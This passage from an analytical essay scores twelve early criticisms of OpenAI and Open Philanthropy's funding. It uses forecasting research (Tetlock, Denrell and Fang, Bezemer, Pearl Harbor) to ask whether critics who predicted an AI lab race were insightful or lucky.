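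A system administrator in the same discussion made a forecast that has proved more accurate than either man's position. When a program answered questions reliably, the administrator usually let it act with as little human input as possible, because checking every step was a nuisance. AI companies have since done much the same. ChatGPT began mainly as a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and by 2026 OpenAI was running agents that could break into another company's systems.

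Karnofsky had given up much of his critique long before that. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had gone from a sceptic of funding work on AI risk to an advocate, and that this was a major reason Open Philanthropy had taken it up. He published this about six months before the OpenAI grant.

A longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains the change. Few recognised experts had endorsed the institute's ideas, and Karnofsky had inferred that the experts had strong arguments against them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he found that many were simply uninterested, or afraid of looking unserious. He also came to think that newer training methods might make agents easier to build than tools and make it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. The institute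 had also become better run.

The man who decided how to respond to OpenAI's critics had recently been a prominent critic, and had concluded that he was wrong about some important things. This could have made him more sympathetic to objections or quicker to discount them. In 2016 he said he now paid more attention to simple arguments that had surprising implications, had no clear flaw, and made many people uncomfortable. Hoffman's argument that a second careful laboratory would make the first one less careful fits that description fairly well.

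### Complaints about GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI decided that GPT-2 was too risky to share quickly, which was roughly the kind of decision Alexander had hoped it would make. According to *Ovid's Unicorns*, an article by the law firm Linklaters, other researchers complained that academics without OpenAI's resources could not study the model, and that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to improve its own reputation.

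Critics were right that academics lacked access to the full GPT-2 model, but only until its release. Academics waited almost nine months for the largest version, although reproductions of the model shortened the wait. Access became a more serious problem with GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the critics of 2019 were objecting only to the decision to withhold GPT-2.

The other complaint makes one claim about danger and another about motive. OpenAI later reported no strong evidence of misuse, which suggests that it had overestimated the danger. Its caution might have prevented some misuse, but this is a weak defence because other people had built similar models by then. The motive is much harder to judge. OpenAI's decision attracted publicity, including a headline about an AI so powerful that it "must be kept locked up for the good of humanity", but this doesn't show that OpenAI made the decision to get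 publicity.

### Twelve objections scored

Each claim in the table has its own verdict because several critics were right about one thing and wrong about another. "Still cited" is a rough judgement of whether the objection often comes up in later arguments about these bets.

| Date | Critic | Predicted or alleged failure | What happened | Verdict | Still cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Karnofsky | The institute is badly run | Its director largely agreed | Right | Yes |
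| May 2012 | Karnofsky | It plans for agents when advanced AI should work as a tool | Chatbots came first, then agents | Partly right | Yes |
| May 2012 | Karnofsky | "Friendly" goals will prove an irrelevant idea | AI that powerful does not exist yet | Untestable so far | Sometimes |
| 14 Dec 2015 | Lawrence, in The Guardian | OpenAI may lack data, and open algorithms will help little without it | OpenAI used public web pages; outsiders had to rebuild its data | Partly right | Rarely |
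| 15 Dec 2015 | Lin, in MIT Technology Review | Nobody has settled who defines a good outcome | People still disagree | Untestable | Rarely |
| Mid-Dec 2015 | Allworth, in Harvard Business Review | Big companies will gain most from OpenAI's free research | They gained a lot, but Microsoft did so by investing | Partly right | Rarely |
| Dec 2015 | Reader replying to hype7 | The founders won't need investors because AI is fairly cheap | OpenAI needed billions of dollars | Wrong | No |
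| Dec 2015 | Basium, on Slate Star Codex | OpenAI may achieve no more than a lone researcher | It became a leading laboratory | Wrong | No |
| By 22 Dec 2015 | Digital Civil Society Lab, quoted by Siegel | A nonprofit may not be enough | OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 | Right | Rarely |
| 26 Dec 2015 | AI investor's blog | OpenAI will choose the wrong methods and be irrelevant | Its methods became the leading ones | Wrong | No |
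| Early 2019 | Researchers, in Linklaters | Withholding GPT-2 deprives academics | They waited almost nine months or rebuilt it | Partly right | Yes |
| Early 2019 | Researchers, in Linklaters | OpenAI is exaggerating the risk for publicity | Little misuse appeared, but the motive is unknown | Untestable | Yes |

That makes two right, four partly right, three wrong and three untestable. Karnofsky's estimate about Friendly goals is the hardest to judge. AI companies now spend heavily on giving their systems the right goals, which counts against him. But they do it mostly by training, and much less through the kind of theory the institute hoped to develop, which counts in his favour. He was also writing about a future with vastly more powerful AI, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

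The totals depend heavily on how strict the judge is. A strict judge who treated every partly right claim as wrong would count two right and seven wrong, while a generous one would count six right and three wrong. Anyone scoring these claims today knows how things turned out, so hindsight may bias the verdicts. The verdicts also don't reflect how confidently each claim was made, so Basium's hedged doubt counts as heavily as a firm prediction would.

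Twelve claims are far too few to estimate how often critics were right, especially as three come from one person. The Slashdot remarks stand out partly because they are about money, so they are a less neutral sample than the first threads under Alexander's essay. The sample also leaves out deleted comments and objections that people made only in private. The private objections may well have been better, since insiders knew more.

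In this small group, the best-known objections weren't always the most accurate. Karnofsky's critique is famous even though he abandoned much of it, while few people know of the Digital Civil Society Lab's objection, which was right. An objection's audience probably affects how well known it becomes a good deal. Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, was already popular, and the Future of Life Institute republished his essay.

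### Critics who wanted opposite things

OpenAI could not have satisfied all of these people. Alexander and the investor wanted it to share less. Lawrence wanted data as well as algorithms to be widely available, and when OpenAI did share less in 2019, researchers complained. But some of these demands conflicted less than they seem to. Alexander was worried about designs for superhuman AI, while the researchers wanted to study a model that made fairly simple mistakes. A laboratory could have met both demands for a while by publishing its early work and becoming more careful later, as Bostrom suggested.

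Lawrence and Alexander disagreed more deeply about how useful a published algorithm is on its own. Lawrence thought it was of little use without data and computing power, in which case Alexander's Dr. Amoral would gain little by downloading it. Alexander avoided this problem by giving Dr. Amoral a supercomputer. If Lawrence was right, publishing algorithms was less dangerous than Alexander thought and less generous than OpenAI claimed. But if OpenAI had taken Lawrence's advice and helped everyone get good data, it would have removed one of Dr. Amoral's obstacles.

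Critics also disagreed about the big technology companies. Allworth objected that OpenAI's plan would probably benefit them. The investor was quite comfortable with Mark Zuckerberg or Google co-founder Larry Page controlling the first superintelligence, reasoning that they were already rich and had no reason to destroy the world. OpenAI could hardly protect the public from these companies and also trust them with AI.

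Open Philanthropy faced an even more awkward conflict, because Karnofsky himself was one of the critics. In 2012 he wanted an AI safety organisation to win endorsements from impressive people and produce innovations outsiders could recognise, "particularly commercially viable ones", to test whether its ideas worked. In 2017 MIRI had little of either, while OpenAI had well-known researchers and was advancing the state of the art. A funder who applied the 2012 critique would probably have preferred OpenAI to MIRI, for some of the same qualities that made OpenAI a credible competitor to DeepMind.

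Hoffman and Fowler both worried that the grant came at the expense of groups like MIRI, but funding those groups instead would have exposed the foundation to Karnofsky's earlier objections about untested theories and missing feedback. The two sets of objections can both be valid, so a funder has to compare the risk that a laboratory will speed up a race with the risk that a small institute will waste money.

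The foundation could also have refused both and waited. Karnofsky had recommended something like this in 2012, when he suggested that donors who cared about human extinction put money aside for better organisations in the future. But waiting leaves less time to use the money if AI arrives sooner than expected.

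## How selection makes some critics look prescient

A critic may be right about a bet through insight or luck, and one correct prediction looks much the same either way. If enough people make predictions, luck alone will give some of them impressive records. We can estimate how many, then ask what would distinguish a critic like Hoffman from the lucky ones.

### What chance alone produces

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 200 critics with no special insight each make five independent predictions about a bet, and each prediction has a 20% chance of coming true. A given critic has a 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64% chance of getting exactly four right and a 0.2⁵ = 0.032% chance of getting all five right, so the chance of getting at least four right is 0.672%.

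That chance is small, but with 200 critics we should expect about 200 × 0.00672 = 1.3 of them to manage it. The probability that nobody does is 0.99328²⁰⁰, or 26%, so there is a 74% chance that at least one critic will look prescient. We should also expect about ten others to get three right.

Two hundred critics isn't outlandish, because Alexander's essay alone drew 798 comments, although few commenters made five predictions. Gardner makes the same point in *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, about an octopus famous for picking football winners. The chance of making eight correct picks in a row is 1 in 256 if each is a coin toss, but millions of people were making predictions about the same World Cup.

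This calculation shows that a critic can build a good record without insight, but not that any particular critic did. Suppose instead that ten of the 200 critics are skilled and have a 60% chance of being right each time, while the other 190 still have a 20% chance. A skilled critic gets at least four out of five right 34% of the time, so we expect 3.4 skilled critics and 1.3 lucky ones with records that good. A critic with such a record is about 73% likely to be skilled, compared with 5% for a critic chosen at random.

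A single correct prediction is much less informative. In the same example, six of the ten skilled critics and 38 of the other 190 would get any one prediction right, so a critic who made one prediction and got it right has only a 14% chance of being skilled. Two correct predictions out of two raise this to 32%. Most people now praised for their foresight about OpenAI are known for one or two predictions.

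### What an objection tells a decision-maker

A funder in 2017 could see that somebody had objected to a bet, but not which predictions would come true. How much the objection should have mattered depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an objection is if the bet will fail than if it will succeed.

Suppose that 30 out of 100 bets will fail, and that critics make a vague objection, such as "this could go badly", to 90% of the failures and 60% of the successes. They then object to 27 bets that will fail and 42 that will succeed. Hearing the objection should therefore raise a funder's estimate of the chance of failure only from 30% to 39% (27 out of 69).

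Now suppose critics make a more discriminating objection to 60% of the failures and 10% of the successes. They object to 18 bets that will fail and seven that will succeed, so a bet that draws this objection has a 72% chance of failing (18 out of 25). This objection misses more failures than the vague one, but it is much more informative when it appears.

| | Vague objection | Discriminating objection |
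|---|---|---|
| Chance of the objection if the bet will fail | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of the objection if the bet will succeed | 60% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 6 |
| Chance of failure once someone objects | 39% | 72% |
| Chance of failure if nobody objects | 10% | 16% |

The ratio is easiest to use with odds. A 30% chance of failure means odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 4.5 to 7, and multiplying by 6 gives 18 to 7, which are the same 39% and 72%.

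People who cite old warnings can usually show only that someone objected to a bet that went badly. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often people made the same objection to bets that went well. Hardly anyone collects those objections, and the twelve objections scored earlier are too few to estimate that rate.

A funder learns less from a warning by someone who worries about most things than from one by someone who seldom worries. The forum post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chances of several kinds of catastrophe. People who thought AI was more dangerous also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks, though they may have been right about all three.

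### When critics share a source

Several critics can be much more persuasive than one if they reached their conclusions separately. If five people make the vague objection independently, the likelihood ratio becomes 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the chance of failure rises from 30% to 76%. If all five had read the same essay and would have objected whenever its author did, the ratio would still be 1.5 and the chance of failure 39%.

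The early critics of OpenAI were somewhere between these cases. Alexander drew on Bostrom's book, and Bostrom had co-written the 2013 race model. When Hassabis warned Musk about openness, he linked Alexander's essay for some of the arguments. His warning is still some evidence, because he knew the field and presumably thought the essay was sound, but the objections from Bostrom, Alexander and Hassabis don't count as three separate discoveries.

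Doubts about OpenAI's nonprofit form seem to have been more independent. Musk raised them in a private email in November 2015, and the Digital Civil Society Lab raised them publicly a month later. The lab's staff are very unlikely to have seen Musk's email, so the agreement between them and Musk is better evidence than two bloggers repeating the same argument.

Shared sources also change the calculation about luck. Suppose the 200 critics belong to 20 groups of ten, and everyone in a group makes the same five predictions. We should still expect an average of 1.3 critics to get at least four right, but the chance that at least one critic does falls from 74% to about 13%. When it does happen, at least ten people are right together, so a whole school of thought appears to have foreseen the outcomes.

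A critic's own predictions can depend on one another too. Someone who predicts in 2017 that OpenAI will need more money, find investors, release products and compete with Google has made four predictions, but all of them become likely if large AI models turn out to be useful. Getting all four right is much less impressive than getting four unrelated predictions right.

### Judging forecasters only after disasters

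The radio station WBAA (2012) published a journalist's account of interviewing the economist Richard Wolff shortly before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Wolff said that a crisis much deeper than anyone understood was coming, and the journalist didn't check this with other economists because Wolff was a Marxist. After the collapse, the journalist recalled, many people searched old forecasts for predictions of doom that had proved right.

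In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use a simulation to show why judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes is a bad way to find good ones. They generated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve centred on zero. A "perfect" forecaster knew everything that anyone could know in advance and gave the best possible estimate. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16.

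The extremist therefore looks better to anyone who checks forecasts only after something extreme has happened. Judging forecasts this way can have serious consequences. Italian prosecutors put six scientists and an official on trial for failing to warn the public about the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted all seven in 2012, and the scientists won their acquittal only in 2015. Experts who expect such treatment have a reason to issue warnings too often.

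Lerch and colleagues point out that the problem goes away if we group forecasts by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. For AI, this would mean collecting every prediction that a new laboratory would cause a dangerous race and counting how many came true. People who argue about OpenAI usually start with the race instead and look for someone who predicted it.

### The records of bold forecasters

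Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, looked for this pattern among real forecasters. They used a Wall Street Journal survey that regularly asked about 50 economists to forecast figures such as inflation and interest rates. According to Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, they took the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted a result as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. They compared each economist's success at predicting extreme results with their overall accuracy.

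Economists who were better at calling extreme results were worse forecasters in general. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) said that the analyst who called the most extreme results, six in total, had the least accurate forecasts of all. They were off by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the other analysts.

Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, ranked first in the survey for 2005 after raising his forecasts for growth and inflation. He had visited a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans and concluded that people must have money to spend. In the two previous periods he had finished 43rd and 49th out of 55.

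Denrell and Fang explain this with a model in which extreme results are rare. A careful forecaster who sees a sign of a boom knows that most such signs are not followed by one, so they predict a result only slightly above average. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang as saying that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls. They will usually be wrong, but will also make most of the correct extreme calls because hardly anyone else makes any.

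An anonymous reviewer on the finance site Daily Speculations complained that Denrell and Fang's three years of data was very little, and that their measure was almost bound to produce their result. The reviewer reported a correlation of 0.53 between an economist's extreme hits and average error. The complaint about the measure is partly fair, because economists who often stray far from the average forecast have more chances to make an extreme hit and also tend to make larger errors. But this is largely what Denrell and Fang were arguing. Their data illustrate the effect of making bold forecasts, and don't show that everyone who gets one right has poor judgement.

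The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a much larger group over a much longer period. He collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, according to Scientific American's *Financial Flimflam*. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that a typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or becoming stronger, and experts divided ten points among the outcomes. The Long Now Foundation (2007) gives a total of 28,000 forecasts, probably because it counted each set of three estimates as one.

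In Keohane's summary, the experts did about as well as chance, and those most in demand made bolder and less accurate predictions. Optimists did no better or worse than pessimists, but how experts thought did matter. Those who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, did better than those who fit everything into one big theory, whom he called hedgehogs.

Tetlock's data also include a correct warning from people who were generally too gloomy. The economist Cochrane (2014) quotes a magazine article on Tetlock's work, which says that the experts who foresaw the break-up of Yugoslavia also expected civil wars in Hungary and Romania. Someone who looked only at their Yugoslavia forecast would have overestimated their foresight.

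Tetlock's later work gives more reason to think that forecasting skill is real. He ran forecasting tournaments and called the most accurate participants superforecasters. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Alexander's review of the resulting book, reports that about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second. The correlation between people's accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65. It would be close to zero if success were only luck.

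Expertise sometimes helps over long periods as well. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on every topic. So we cannot rule out real foresight about AI laboratories over ten years.

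### How far this applies to critics of OpenAI

We can't judge from these studies whether Hoffman or Alexander is a good forecaster. The economists answered the same kinds of question repeatedly, and Tetlock's experts made dozens of predictions each, so researchers could compare their hits with their misses. Most critics of OpenAI made only one or two predictions, often without a date or a probability.

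This is a common problem with old forecasts. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that critics accuse of ignoring a forecast, had encountered it too. Its employee lukeprog looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts have been over ten years or more, and reported in *How feasible is long range forecasting* that he had learned little, because many forecasts were too vague to score, others were hard to check, and few people had said how confident they were.

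Denrell thinks that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. This is a sensible starting point for anyone tempted to trust a critic's view of the next bet because they were right about the last one. But it gives no reason to think Hoffman's judgement is worse than average. Denrell and Fang's result is about forecasts far from what most people expected, and Hoffman's may not have been that unusual. He had found nobody in the AI risk community who would defend OpenAI's original plan, so his view may have been fairly ordinary among the people he talked to.

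Unlike the economists in the survey, who gave only a figure for inflation, Hoffman and Alexander gave arguments. Readers can assess those arguments without knowing how often either critic has been right.

### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

Historians faced a similar question after Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American codebreakers had been reading Japanese diplomatic messages for more than a year, and investigators later found many clues that an attack was coming. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter asked why officials hadn't put these clues together.

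She used "signals" to mean clues to the real attack and "noise" to mean everything irrelevant or misleading. She mainly concluded that officials had plenty of signals but far more noise. Many reports pointed to an attack on South-East Asia, the Philippines or the Soviet Union, and commanders in Hawaii were worried about sabotage. After the attack, it was easy to tell which reports had mattered.

In January 1941, the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumour that Japan was planning a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. Naval intelligence didn't believe it. The rumour was right about the place and method more than ten months in advance, but it came through a Peruvian diplomat, and Japanese planning had barely begun. Officials who acted on every rumour of that quality would have repeatedly moved the fleet in response to false alarms.

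The historian David Kahn disagreed with this account. He argued that the main problem was missing information, since none of the decoded messages said that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor. Another objection is that noise can excuse almost any failure, because some irrelevant information is always present. Part of an intelligence officer's job is to sort through it and follow up the most serious possibilities.

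The second objection is particularly strong in OpenAI's case. Open Philanthropy had time to investigate, could ask OpenAI questions every week, and didn't have to make the grant. It also found Alexander's essay among the other criticism and listed it as a source, so noise doesn't excuse it for missing the objection to openness. Noise is a better excuse for missing the racing objection, which in early 2017 appeared mostly in a mathematical paper and part of Bostrom's work on openness. But both came from FHI, which Open Philanthropy was funding.

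### Bezemer's test for economists

The most direct attempt to separate good warnings from lucky ones is Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*. After the financial crisis, central bankers and politicians said that nobody had predicted it. Bezemer, an economist at Groningen University, knew that he could easily find people who had, but also that a stopped clock is right twice a day. He therefore credited an analyst only if four conditions held:

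- The analyst explained how they had reached the conclusion.
- They went beyond predicting a fall in house prices and explained how it would lead to a recession.
- They made the prediction themselves, in public.
- They gave some indication of when it would happen.

Twelve people passed, including Nouriel Roubini and Robert Shiller. Bezemer then looked for a common approach, because he expected lucky guessers to have little theory in common. He found that the twelve shared a concern with debt and how it links household finances, banks and the wider economy, which the official models of the time mostly left out. Naked Capitalism's *Anticipating Financial Instability* (2009) argued that this shared concern separated them from "permabears", who always expect markets to fall.

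Bezemer started with people who had been right, so he couldn't say how many others used the same approach and wrongly predicted a crisis in some other year or country. Cochrane made a similar objection to all arguments about who saw the crisis coming. He thought that finding successes in old blog posts "proves nothing" unless someone assembles the whole forecast record. City AM's *Ignore the cranks* argued more rudely that with so many cranks saying so many things, one was bound to be right eventually.

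The shared approach is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who share a theory tend to be right or wrong together, like the groups of ten critics who all make the same predictions. Tetlock's results add to the doubt. Bezemer looked for one framework behind the warnings, but Tetlock found that experts who rely on one big theory usually make worse predictions.

Bezemer was fairly lenient about details. Dean Baker predicted that the American economy would shrink by 0.7% in 2007, but it grew by 2%, and the recession officially began that December. Bezemer called the prediction "only slightly premature". Kurt Richebächer had already written in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future", though he was more definite in 2006.

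Roubini's later record fits Denrell and Fang's findings. Keohane reports that in January 2009 he predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March he expected the S&P 500, an index of American shares, to fall below 600 that year, but it ended the year above 1,115. These misses don't make his earlier reasoning about housing wrong, but they suggest that people should have judged his later arguments on their merits instead of trusting him because he had predicted the crash.

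Bezemer's strictest condition was about timing, and it excluded a warning that closely resembles the racing objection. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told a meeting of central bankers that bad incentives in deregulated financial markets were putting the economy at risk. Rajan didn't say when trouble would come, so Bezemer left him out. Hoffman's essay would fail the same condition, because he publicly explained his reasoning and how a rivalry would lead to harm but gave no dates.

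Leaving Rajan out makes sense when testing forecasting models, but less sense when deciding what a careful person should have done. A regulator who took Rajan seriously could have changed the incentives without knowing whether the crisis would come in 2007 or 2012, and a funder could have asked OpenAI and DeepMind to agree on safety measures without knowing when they would start to race.

### Why a specific mechanism counts for more

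The best reply to the selection argument is that some critics plainly weren't guessing. It seems unfair to compare a critic with a lucky guesser if the critic named a specific mechanism, derived it from incentives that apply to everyone, and published it before the event.

This point has a lot of merit. Suppose a bet has a 50% chance of doing harm, in any of five equally likely ways. Someone who guesses that it will do harm has a 50% chance of being right, but someone who also guesses how has only a 10% chance, so a correct mechanism is harder to get by luck. Giving a mechanism also makes the critic's general record less important. Cochrane wrote that even a psychic who was always right about bubbles would be of little use to economics unless other people could write down and repeat the method. Anyone can apply the reasoning in Hoffman's essay or the 2013 model to a new pair of laboratories.

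One weakness of the reply, however, is that general incentives can support opposite predictions. One of Hoffman's readers used them to argue that openness would prevent a race, and Anthropic's supporters use them to argue that competition makes companies more careful. Each argument includes a mechanism, as Hoffman's does. If enough people publish arguments like these, one will match events, just as one of the 200 guessers will.

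An argument from general incentives applies to almost every new laboratory, including harmless ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that critics who reason this way object to 95% of harmful laboratories and 90% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so hearing the objection raises the estimated probability that a laboratory is harmful from 30% to only about 31%.

But even when the fact that somebody raised an objection is very weak evidence, a funder can learn from the argument itself. Suppose the funder's 30% estimate covered only other dangers because the funder hadn't thought about racing. If the argument persuades it that there is also a 20% chance of serious harm from racing in the cases that would otherwise go well, its estimate should rise to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%. A funder that had already allowed for racing would learn nothing new from the argument, so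 it matters a great deal whether Open Philanthropy had.

### The racing objection as a test

The racing objection does well on several counts. The 2013 model predates all three bets, and Hoffman published his essay more than five years before ChatGPT. He also named a mechanism, in which each laboratory hurries because it trusts itself more than its rival. That mechanism fits OpenAI's rush to launch a chatbot after it heard that Anthropic, which didn't exist when Hoffman wrote, was working on one. Hoffman was writing about OpenAI and DeepMind, and we would have no particular reason to expect a guess about those two to fit a different pair of laboratories.

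We should be careful with that example, though, since people remember it partly because it fits. Anthropic also held back its first chatbot in 2022, and in September 2026 Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators. A fair test would list every time a laboratory gained a close competitor and check whether it then became less careful. There would be few cases, and it would be hard to tell what each laboratory would have done without that competitor.

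Part of the prediction was also easy, because most people would expect a second rich organisation to compete with the first if both were building the same thing. If an ordinary observer in 2017 would have given competition a 70% chance, even a critic who was certain of it outscores that observer by a factor of only about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7) when it happens. The claim that competition would make careful people less careful was riskier. If the observer gave that a 20% chance and the critic 60%, the critic outscores the observer by a factor of three if it happened, but the evidence that it did is more mixed than the evidence for a race.

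The number of people who made the objection is a poor guide to how serious the danger was. If critics had been responding only to the evidence, Anthropic should have drawn more objections of this kind than OpenAI, but it seems to have drawn fewer. A funder in 2021 therefore couldn't safely have taken the smaller number of objections as a good sign.

The objection also depended on facts that critics didn't have. In the 2013 model, the danger from a second team depends on how hostile the teams are to each other, and Hoffman couldn't have known how hostile OpenAI and DeepMind were. The danger of a race was easier to foresee inside OpenAI, because Musk had told his colleagues how much he feared a DeepMind victory.

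Open Philanthropy could have learned some of this before it made the grant, without judging who was a good forecaster. It was already talking to other AI laboratories. It could have asked people at DeepMind whether OpenAI's arrival had changed their plans, and people at OpenAI how they would feel if DeepMind built advanced AI first.
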